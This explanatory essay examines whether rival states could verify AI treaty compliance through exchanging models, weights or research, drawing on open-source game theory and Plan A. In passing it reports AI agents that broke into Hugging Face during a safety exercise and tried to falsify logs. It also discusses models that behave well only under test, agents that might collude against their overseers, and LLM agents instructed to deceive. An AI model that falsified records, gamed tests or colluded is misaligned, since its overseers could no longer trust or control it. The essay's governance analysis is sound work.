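# Whether mutual disclosure of AI model designs can verify treaty compliance

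## What a treaty would need to know about a model

Mutual disclosure is a proposed way for rival states to check that each is keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence (AI). Each state, or the companies it answers for, would show the other the research behind its AI systems, the written account of how they should behave, their code, or the complete trained models. The hope is that each state could then tell whether its rival complies without relying on the rival's word.

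The United States and China are the obvious parties to such a treaty, but they have no agreement of this sort. After a summit in late September 2026, they committed to continuing talks on advanced AI and setting up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to reach technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers drafted a much more ambitious agreement, under which the two countries would each independently assess compliance.

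Earlier arms control suggests why each side would insist on checking. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations unlikely to threaten their security. Harack and colleagues expect that AI's strategic value may lead governments to demand verification, as they did for chemical weapons.

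### What it means to verify

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) use "verify" to mean that nations could detect non-compliance, ideally before the violator gained a meaningful advantage. Harack and colleagues define it more loosely, as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. The stricter definition is better for judging disclosure, because a state could learn a great deal from its rival's files and still be unable to detect a violation.

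This literature often describes an operator (many authors say "Prover"), who runs the model and wants others to believe that it complies, and a verifier, who checks. Under a mutual agreement each state plays both roles, and Harack and colleagues assume that each will try to demonstrate its own compliance while looking for ways around the rules. Nobody expects verification to provide certainty. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he defended the treaty's inspections as good enough.

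MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that an agreement to halt or limit AI development requires knowing where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the AIs trained on them can do. Much of what a verifier needs to know is therefore about chips rather than models. A disclosed model bears most directly on the third item.

### What a state could disclose

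A developer makes a model in stages, and each stage produces something that one state could give to another. The developer first writes code for a calculation that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers. The developer sets these numbers at random, then runs a training procedure that changes them little by little until the calculation's outputs fit a large body of examples. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. The developer then deploys the model, usually with standing instructions and often with tools.

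Research papers and training code show how a developer builds its models and what it may be able to build next. They don't show what a particular training run produced, since the same code with different data produces a different model. A verifier can test some research by repeating it, but it is much harder to tell whether the other side has sent all of it. Harack and colleagues call shared knowledge authentic if it is true as far as the sender knows and comes from an agreed process, and complete if the sender has withheld nothing relevant. They think establishing completeness may be impossible in some domains.

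Training data show what a model had the chance to learn, including material that a treaty might forbid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of prohibited biological sequences. The data don't show what the model actually learned. The architecture is the layout of the model's calculation: the number of layers, their width and how they connect. It shows the model's size and roughly what it costs to run, but almost nothing about its behaviour, because a model can have the same architecture before and after training.

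A model consists of its weights and architecture. Anyone who has both and the necessary hardware can run the model, ask it anything, and modify it. But the weights and architecture contain no reliable record of how the model was made, and they don't show how its owner is using it.

Other disclosures concern the model's intended behavior. A model specification is a developer's written statement of how it intends its model to behave, but it does not show whether training achieved this. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every exchange with a deployed model. It shows what the operator wants in one deployment, but the model may not follow it, and the operator can rewrite it in a minute.

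Scaffolding is the software, tools and permissions that let a model act as an agent, such as a loop that feeds its output back to it, a web browser, a command line and passwords. Disclosing it would show what the system can reach, but not what it will do with that access. According to VOA, citing Reuters, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify logs to conceal it. The same weights behind a chat window, with no tools or network access, could not have done this unaided.

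Existing practice falls well short of most of this. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that developers generally give evaluators only "black box" access, meaning evaluators can ask the model questions and read the answers but cannot inspect training data, algorithms or weights. Baker and colleagues would require far more, including declarations of weights, training and usage data, and training code. But operators would make these declarations through technology built to keep the contents confidential, rather than hand them to a rival, so the verifier would learn little beyond whether the operator complies.

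### Why weights are not like source code

Suppose a bank's software must refuse loans to minors. A programmer has written a line in the source code such as "if age is below 18, refuse", and a patient inspector can find it. Source code can also surprise its readers, especially when it has millions of lines, but programmers wrote those lines to state what the program should do.

A trained model has no such line. A single unit in it might compute

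$$0.8a - 1.3b + 0.2$$

and pass the result on if it is above zero. Here $a$ and $b$ are themselves the outputs of other units, which depend on still others. Nobody chose 0.8. The training procedure arrived at it because, given all the other numbers at the time, it made the outputs fit the examples slightly better. A model with a hundred billion weights, at two bytes each, is a file of about 200 gigabytes consisting of numbers like this. If the model refuses to help attack a power station, the refusal comes from a great many of them acting together on certain inputs, and no entry in the file reads "do not attack power stations".

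A verifier who receives a model's weights knows every step of the arithmetic and can reproduce it, but learns very little from the weights alone about what the arithmetic accomplishes. To find out, the verifier has to run the model on inputs of its choosing or use tools that analyse the model's internal activity. Harack and colleagues doubt that human inspectors could add much to what their tools provide when examining something as large as a big model or its training data.

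Identifying a model's file is far easier than understanding it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit does. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore publish the hash of its weights now and reveal the weights later, and the verifier can confirm that they are the ones the operator committed to. Harack builds on the more general idea of a cryptographic commitment, which securely identifies data without revealing any of it. However, hashes don't show how similar two files are. If one weight in a hundred billion changes, the new hash is no more like the old one than the hash of an unrelated file would be.

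### Four kinds of claim

"This model complies with the treaty" can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each.

A treaty can rely on a claim about a model's file, such as that the model has a certain number of weights or scores below some mark on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. The claim stays true or false for as long as nobody changes the file.

It can be a claim about the model's making: the developer trained it with this data, or with this much computing power. This is a statement about a past event, and the size of the file does not settle it. For a standard language model, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about

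$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That is just under $10^{25}$, which Wasil and colleagues give as the approximate figure for the most powerful systems of 2024. Train the same architecture on 30 trillion tokens and the total comes to $1.8 \times 10^{25}$. A treaty with its limit at $10^{25}$ would treat the two runs differently, yet they produce files of the same size.

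A claim can also concern what is running now, for example that the system answering requests in a data centre uses a particular weights file, system prompt and scaffolding. Such a claim can become false within an hour, because an operator can swap one set of weights for another without outsiders seeing any change.

The last kind of claim is that the system will not do X in the future, including in situations no one has yet tried. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements solely about intentions from their study, on the ground that a declaration of intent is not a verifiable claim. A promise about conduct is slightly easier to verify, since someone might observe the consequences of a breach, but only after the breach has occurred.

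Baker and colleagues divide the problem differently. Their verifier checks that the operator generated its models and outputs as declared, that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, and that there is no undeclared large-scale use of computing power. The first check covers claims about how a model was made and what is running, and the second covers claims about the file. The scheme has no separate check for future conduct, which it covers only to the extent that tests of a model's current tendencies are good evidence of how it will behave later.

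Their check for undeclared use addresses a difficulty that can affect any of the four kinds. An undeclared model is any model, including a copy or altered version of another, that a party runs without disclosing it. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a large amount of varied evidence to prove it lacks one. This difficulty arises whenever a treaty's text contains a word like "every" or "only".

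### States A and B

Take two rival states, A and B, which agree on three duties:

1. Each will declare every training run above a compute threshold.
2. Each will deploy only models that pass an agreed test.
3. Each will ensure that its AI agents do not attack the other's critical infrastructure.

People have proposed similar rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, some of which set a compute threshold. Baker and colleagues include regular testing of the most advanced models among their hypothetical rules. The duty about agents resembles a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), to design AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of their time, given a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult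 for later ones.

| Duty | Claims about the file | Claims about making | Claims about what is running now | Claims about future conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare large training runs | | Each declared run used the stated compute; there were no others above the threshold | | |
| Deploy only models that pass | This model passes the test | | The deployed models are ones that passed; there are no others | |
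| No attacks by agents | | | The agents in use are the ones that the state has vouched for | They will not attack |

The testing duty leaves open what A and B must test. If they test bare weights, the result does not cover the same weights with a new system prompt and a set of hacking tools. If they test the whole system, the result may no longer hold after any change to the prompt or tools. Baker and colleagues stress that even if a state confirmed beyond doubt that a model scores below some threshold on a risk evaluation, it could still need a separate analysis to know whether the score addresses the risk that worried it.

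The duty about attacks covers both accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, a distinction drawn by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed. As A and B have worded their agreement, A breaks it either way. If an agent accidentally does something that A never asked for, the relevant facts are about the model and its surroundings. They are about A's government if the attack is deliberate, because the agent may be doing exactly what that government told it to do. Even after an attack, B may struggle to prove its case because victims of cyber attacks generally cannot reliably tell who attacked them, as Harack and colleagues note.

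People disagree about how much of this A and B could settle by showing each other their models. The most hopeful view is that exchange is enough. Game theorists have described program equilibrium, in which two programs that can read each other keep a bargain because neither owner gains by submitting a different program, and AI agents are programs of a sort. A more modest view is that exchange is one useful source of evidence among several. Wasil and colleagues, for example, include possible code reviews within one of their ten verification methods, none of which they consider foolproof. Others think exchange is too risky because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance also reveals what a rival could exploit. Some would replace exchange with narrow checks, such as re-running a sample of recorded computations, that test one aspect of compliance and reveal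 as little else as possible. Harack argues for proving compliance without revealing the underlying secrets. The scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is narrower still. It checks whether an operator has described its computing work accurately, but not whether the treaty allows that work.

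## The case that agents who can read each other's code can keep a bargain

Game theorists have studied games played by computer programs that act for their owners and can read each other's source code before they move. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this field open-source game theory. They apply it to institutions as well as software, because companies can read each other's bylaws much as programs can read each other's code. The field's central result is that two programs that can read each other can keep a bargain their owners would both break if they chose their moves in secret. This is good news for rival states considering showing each other their AI systems.

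### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose states A and B have agreed that their AI agents will not attack each other's critical infrastructure. Each then decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep the agreement (cooperate) or break it (defect). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs for this kind of game, called the Prisoner's Dilemma. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

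| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Promising to cooperate beforehand doesn't help, because each player still gets more by defecting.

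In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

A simple program can sustain cooperation in this game. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, the texts match and each state gets 2. If B submits something else instead, A's program finds that the texts differ and defects, so B gets 1 at best. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Two programs that always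 defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This solution is fragile. If B's programmer adds a comment, which has no effect on how the program runs, the two texts are no longer identical and both programs defect. Critch points out that the same thing happens if one program is in C++ and the other in Python. A and B build their AI systems separately, so a test for identical text would fail from the start.

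### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Critch describes one called FairBot, which searches all proofs of up to $k$ characters for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

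Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as the formal system proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so it never gets the payoff of 0. If the other program always defects, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects. If the other program always cooperates, FairBot finds a short proof and cooperates, provided that $k$ is large enough for the proof to fit. A limit of a billion characters would be plenty, though ten would be far too few even for this short proof.

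Two FairBots can cooperate with each other, but it is difficult to see how. Each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first. A proof would seem to need to show that A's program proves that B's program proves that A's program proves, and so on forever. No finite proof could contain all that, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome without hints, himself included, got it wrong at first. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% of them predicted defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

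The two programs cooperate if $k$ is large. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, explains why. Let $C$ be the statement "the two FairBots cooperate". Anyone who reads the programs can prove that if $C$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, then $C$ is true, because the programs would find the proof and act on it. By Löb's theorem, whenever a formal system can prove "if $C$ is provable, then $C$ is true", it can also prove $C$. So a proof of $C$ exists, the programs find it, and they cooperate.

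The argument uses a self-referential sentence, $\Psi$, which means "if $\Psi$ is provable, then the two programs cooperate". Logicians know how to construct such sentences.

1. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. The formal system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $\Psi$ is provable.
2. Combining $\Psi$ with the fact that $\Psi$ is provable gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof, and so they cooperate.
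4. These steps establish that if $\Psi$ is provable, the programs cooperate. But that is just what $\Psi$ means, so they amount to a proof of $\Psi$.
5. Since $\Psi$ has a proof after all, the programs cooperate.

The endless chain never appears, because a single sentence about itself takes its place.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching eventually, so Critch proved a bounded version. Every step above adds characters to the proof, and he showed that the total stays within the limit once $k$ passes some threshold. His proof relied on assumptions about how efficiently the formal system can handle its own proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since chosen a specific formal system, proved a weaker efficiency condition that is still sufficient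 for the argument, and verified the whole argument with proof-checking software.

A pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. If B replaces its FairBot with a program that defects, A's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well, so B gets 1 instead of 2. Unlike the program that compares texts, FairBot can cooperate with a program whose text differs from its own. Critch proved that any two programs cooperate, given large enough limits, if each meets a fairness condition, roughly that it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. A and B could therefore write their programs in different languages without consulting each other about the details.

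Searching through every string of characters for a proof would take impossibly long, but Critch and colleagues point out that the owners could put the right proof at the front of the list, and both programs would then finish in a fraction of a second. They also show that cooperation doesn't require certainty. In one variant, a program cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that the other will cooperate with probability at least $q$. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least $2q-1$, which is 90% when $q$ is 95%.

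They also suggest how the idea might work for human institutions. Representatives of two institutions would inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel, and then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. If each institution really does have a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. This is the closest the theory comes to a treaty based on mutual disclosure. But the inspectors would have to establish what the other institution's policy really is, whereas a program in the mathematical version can simply read the other program's code.

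### Surprises under full visibility

Suppose A and B each choose a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Critch and colleagues proved that the two programs both defect when $k$ is large, even though each is more lenient than FairBot and never defects against a program that would have cooperated. A proof that both programs will defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

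They conclude from this that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first move from "trust them unless we have proof of betrayal" to "withhold trust until we have proof of cooperation". If A and B restrain themselves partly because neither is sure what the other is planning, greater openness could give each of them grounds to expect an attack.

They conjectured, but could not prove, that FairBot defects against the trusting program while the trusting program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved this for their formal system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's text produces the trusting program, and making the same swap in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. A state that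 submitted the trusting program would get 0, and a rival that submitted FairBot would get 3.

Specialists make mistakes about these programs too. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Their answer was that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large $k$, it defects against everything. They also worked through all 78 pairings of twelve programs and could settle only 69. The other nine depend on an open question in logic about how long a proof has to be to show that another proof search will fail. Each of these programs is a few lines long and fully disclosed, so difficulty in predicting how two systems will interact is no sign that either side has withheld information.

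### Running the other program

B's program could avoid proofs by running A's program to see what it does. But if A's program works the same way, it will run B's program, which will run A's again, and the simulations will never end. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the other program's move.

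When two of these programs meet, each new simulation has a chance $\epsilon$ of being the last. The average number of program runs in a chain is $1/\epsilon$, or ten if $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The innermost program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on outwards until the real programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for games with many rounds that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

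A program that always defects does badly against this one. With probability $\epsilon$, Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking and the defector gets 3. The rest of the time it simulates the defector, sees it defect and defects too, so the defector gets 1. The defector's average payoff is

$$3\epsilon + 1(1-\epsilon) = 1 + 2\epsilon,$$

which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating whenever $\epsilon$ is below $1/2$. Defecting only some of the time doesn't pay either. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that cooperates with probability $p$ averages $1 + 2\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)p$. If $\epsilon$ is below $1/2$, this rises steadily with $p$ until it reaches 2 at full cooperation.

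Oesterheld's program is simpler than FairBot, but it cooperates with a defector with probability $\epsilon$, which FairBot never does. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, state A has a one-in-ten chance of holding back when B attacks. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.01 lowers that chance to one in a hundred, but two such programs then need 100 nested runs on average when they meet.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical than proof, partly because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation also treats programs that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs. They note that simulation becomes a problem with more than two players. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both others starts $2-2\epsilon$ new simulations on average, which is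 nearly two for small $\epsilon$, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. A treaty between the United States and China might avoid this problem, but one that included a third AI power would need a different program.

A and B would not have to agree on a method. Oesterheld proved in his 2022 note that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other, and that each pairing is an equilibrium. The program that compares texts, however, defects against all the others.

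### What if each side sees only part of the other?

Rival states are unlikely to show each other everything, so theory about partial disclosure is more relevant. In Duclaux and colleagues' version of the game, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A "transparency map" determines which belief each possible opponent produces. Under full transparency, the belief always assigns probability 1 to the right program, and with no transparency, it is the same for every opponent.

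They proved that information about the other program can be useless for keeping a bargain. If each player can make its program do anything without changing what the other player sees, and players don't randomise between programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, where A and B both defect. For example, A could give B the complete architecture of its AI model. A can still train a model with that architecture either to attack power stations or to leave them alone, so B's program has nothing relevant to respond to. Even a large disclosure can therefore achieve nothing, but a small one might be enough if it shows something that A would have to change to cheat.

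Duclaux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to black-box tests, in which B sees only a model's answers. A could build a model that behaves well on the test questions and differently on everything else. They conclude that such tests can deter cheating only if the model cannot distinguish test inputs from those it receives in real use.

They then ran an experiment with eight programs to find out how much transparency is needed for cooperation. The programs included FairBot, the trusting program, tit for tat, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each side scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored −1. Under full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria: one where the programs always cooperate, one where they always defect, and one in between where both cooperate $11/18$ of the time. FairBot was the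 only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players chose it with probability at least $1/9$.

They simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common, to see which of these equilibria might arise in practice. Every population that began with a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation.

The researchers measured partial transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removed, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In one set of trials, programs that behaved similarly were hard to tell apart, and in the other, programs with similar source code were. The researchers also varied how cautious the programs were. A program with a caution level of 0.8 would cooperate only if it saw at least an 80% chance that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it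 knew the opponent's identity for certain.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed much less transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when the information was about behaviour and 0.07 when it was about text. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

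These thresholds should not reassure A and B much. In the experiment, each program's opponent was one of eight known programs, so a little information could rule out most of the dangerous ones. State A could submit any program, including one its engineers had designed to resemble a harmless one. The sharp thresholds also depend on how Duclaux and colleagues resolved two pairings whose outcomes logic does not determine. When they resolved them the other way, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

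They also worried about cooperation between AI systems. Developers sometimes have these systems check on one another, and systems that know a lot about each other might collude against the people in charge. A and B would have to consider this risk, because transparency that helps their agents keep the states' bargain might also help the agents collude against both states.

### Language models as readers and players

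Until recently, people had to write the programs in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could write them instead. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the strategies to find the right answers.

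The most accurate model was o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. With comments removed but names intact, it was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the strategies' names with meaningless ones, it scored 88.0%, and when they scrambled every name in the code, it scored 84.2%. It was evidently following the logic of the code, not just recognising famous strategies. Models had more trouble with strategies that made random choices. Newer models would probably do better, but B would need to know much more than this about A's agents. The test involved a single, very simple opponent over ten rounds, and the code came from a public library whose contributors had no reason to mislead their readers.

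In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could rewrite them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where that would help. This last group tried to exploit its opponents most often and was the only one to make much use of feints, programs that seem designed to mislead. Another language model classified the programs, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The agents in the last group didn't do much better than their opponents as a result of these tactics.

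The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round, and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, but increasingly by rewriting their programs in response to what the opponent had done. States might similarly rely on a rival's record once they have one, though a record is little help if the first serious breach is the one that matters.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kind of agent would take over if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. In a more complicated game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both. The experiments support the claim that AI agents can read and use each other's code, but give no reason to expect that they will generally cooperate as a result.

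### How well the theorems fit a state's AI systems

The theorems assume that programs finish running, or that the rules treat an unfinished program as a defector. AI systems can easily satisfy this assumption, because a model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, and its operator can limit the number of tokens and steps. The resources required are more of a problem, at least for simulation, because B would have to run A's whole agent, perhaps dozens of times, in a convincing copy of its real operating environment.

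They also assume that the players know the payoffs, and here the two approaches differ. FairBot needs only that each state prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. However tempting it is to attack a rival that holds back, FairBot never gives anyone the chance. Oesterheld's program is more sensitive. Suppose the payoff for being the only one to defect is 5 instead of 3, and $\epsilon$ is close to zero. B could submit a program that cooperates at random three-quarters of the time. A's program simulates it with fresh random numbers, so A also cooperates about three-quarters of the time, independently of what B really does. B's average payoff is then

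$$2\cdot\tfrac{9}{16} + 5\cdot\tfrac{3}{16} + 0\cdot\tfrac{3}{16} + 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} = 2.125,$$

which is more than it would get by keeping the bargain. A cannot find out from B's code how much B's government would value a successful attack. And if either government thinks it would win an unrestrained contest outright, it may prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, in which case no choice of programs will hold the bargain together.

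Proof-based cooperation also requires that a program's behaviour can be proved from its code. In the theorems, "cooperate" is one output in response to one input. An AI agent takes thousands of actions in situations that nobody has listed, and B would need a definition of "attack" precise enough for a formal proof. Duclaux and colleagues accept that their "toy programs" are far from neural networks, and hope that tools for analysing a model's internal activity will help to close the gap. Critch and colleagues argue that similar results may hold for agents that form beliefs without formal logic, as long as they can reason about computations and about how much effort it takes to reach a conclusion. That would help B's system to reason about A's, but would not make A's system any easier to understand. FairBot defects against code it can't analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. If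 A and B both used FairBot's rule on models that neither could prove anything about, both would defect and get 1 each.

They might avoid this problem by disclosing something simpler than the model. In the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, language models wrote short Python programs to play the game, and only those programs had to be readable. Similarly, A could let its agents reach the outside world only through a short program that blocks connections to a list of B's power stations and hospitals. B could plausibly prove things about such a program. But the program would stop only the attacks it could detect, and whether A's agents attacked through computers in another country would still depend on the model.

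The least realistic assumption is that the program a player submits is the one that plays. The theorems assume this because the game runs only the submitted programs, but no one enforces that rule between states. A could hand over the weights of a well-behaved model and run a different one, or run both, and reading the first model's code would not help B. A could then change what its agents do without changing anything B sees. If B could do the same, the theorem about partial transparency would apply to both, and the stable outcome would again be mutual defection.

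## The case for rival states exchanging research, specifications and weights

Program equilibrium breaks down if a state can submit one program and run another. People who want states to disclose their AI systems therefore rarely suggest that A and B simply send each other their models. They instead propose opening up the research that produces the models, publishing the instructions that agents must follow, or starting with models that anyone can already download. These proposals suit different duties in A and B's treaty.

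### Total research transparency

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group calls its proposal Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that Plan A's first principle is to buy time and its second is total research transparency.

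Under total research transparency, the leading developers' algorithms, code, documentation and experiments would be open to the public and to both governments, but the weights would stay secret.

Companies would train models only in special research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logged its work. The logs would go into two databases. One would hold the weights, records of the models' internal activity, some training data and some training settings, and nobody, including the company's own researchers, could look inside it. The other would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems that help with the research. Anyone could request material from this database, and a public archive would keep a copy of everything that left the data centre.

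Plan A would make it harder to smuggle out weights by limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auctioning the capacity. The speed limit is weak on its own, because a 200-gigabyte model could leave in 2.3 days and a model a hundred times larger in about 230 days. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, says smuggling would take decades, which implies a much larger model or a slower connection. A smuggler would also have to keep winning the auction and disguise the weights in data that anyone could inspect.

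Outsiders could still experiment on models without having their weights. Anyone could buy computing time in a research data centre and run tests on a half-trained model, on the same terms as the company's staff. This would give B's scientists far more than the usual black-box access to a finished product. They could see how A's model changed during training and try training a version of it further.

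Finished models would move to separate data centres that run only approved models. Agents doing dangerous work there, such as building chip-making equipment, would have to keep logs, while some everyday uses would leave no record. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, says consumers could use only up to 100,000 top-end AI chips' worth of computing without records, compared with up to 100 billion chips' worth with full records. It objects that governments could then read almost everything people do with AI.

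Plan A would help most with verifying that countries declare large training runs. B could see the logs and code for every run that A carried out in a monitored data centre. The project thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Plan A would also help with the testing duty, because B could run the agreed test itself. It would help less with the duty not to attack. The research record might reveal that A had trained a model to break into power stations, but B would need logs of what A's agents did afterwards to tell whether it had attacked any, and A's military and intelligence services would be very reluctant to provide them.

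### Why make the research public?

Suppose a company in state A wants to disguise an illegal training run as a legal one. If only a few government auditors read its logs, it may be able to guess what they will check. If the logs are public, it also has to fool academics, campaigners and rival companies, and it can't predict what all of them will look for. Rival companies have the expertise to spot a violation and a strong incentive to report it.

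On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, supported total research transparency after trying to investigate companies without it. METR had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their AI systems. It had to prepare its questions in advance and show how each related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked.

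The METR author also thinks openness would make vague rules easier to enforce. Many AI companies say they try not to put "too much training pressure" on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such pressure can teach the model to hide what it is doing. A treaty could hardly define "too much" for every case, but if outsiders could watch the training, they could object to particular cases as they happened.

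Plan A predicts that publication would also reduce the incentive to race. Today, a company that finds a better algorithm can keep it secret and get ahead. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but a company might develop one that reasons in unreadable numbers for fear that a competitor will do so first. Under Plan A, the company would see immediately if a competitor tried this. It would also have to share its own results, so switching to unreadable reasoning would make its models harder to monitor without giving it a lead.

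This argument works better for companies than for states. The same discovery could be more useful to the state with more chips, even if both states learn of it on the same day. A state that expects the deal to collapse might want to learn as much as possible beforehand. Any covert project could also use the published algorithms while publishing nothing itself, a risk that Plan A accepts.

The scenario includes an example of how publication might work. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would allow a model to keep learning after its release, and researchers around the world notice. The technique could be very valuable, but safety assessments depend on studying a model before release, and they would be much less informative if the model could gain new abilities later. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want to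 ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it in both countries.

Nobody in this story has broken a rule. Publication lets the Americans learn of the research early enough to ask for a new rule, which is valuable but doesn't verify compliance with an existing one. Once the ban exists, publication can help each country check that the other is observing it. A and B's treaty already contains specific duties, so the same disclosures would let them verify more.

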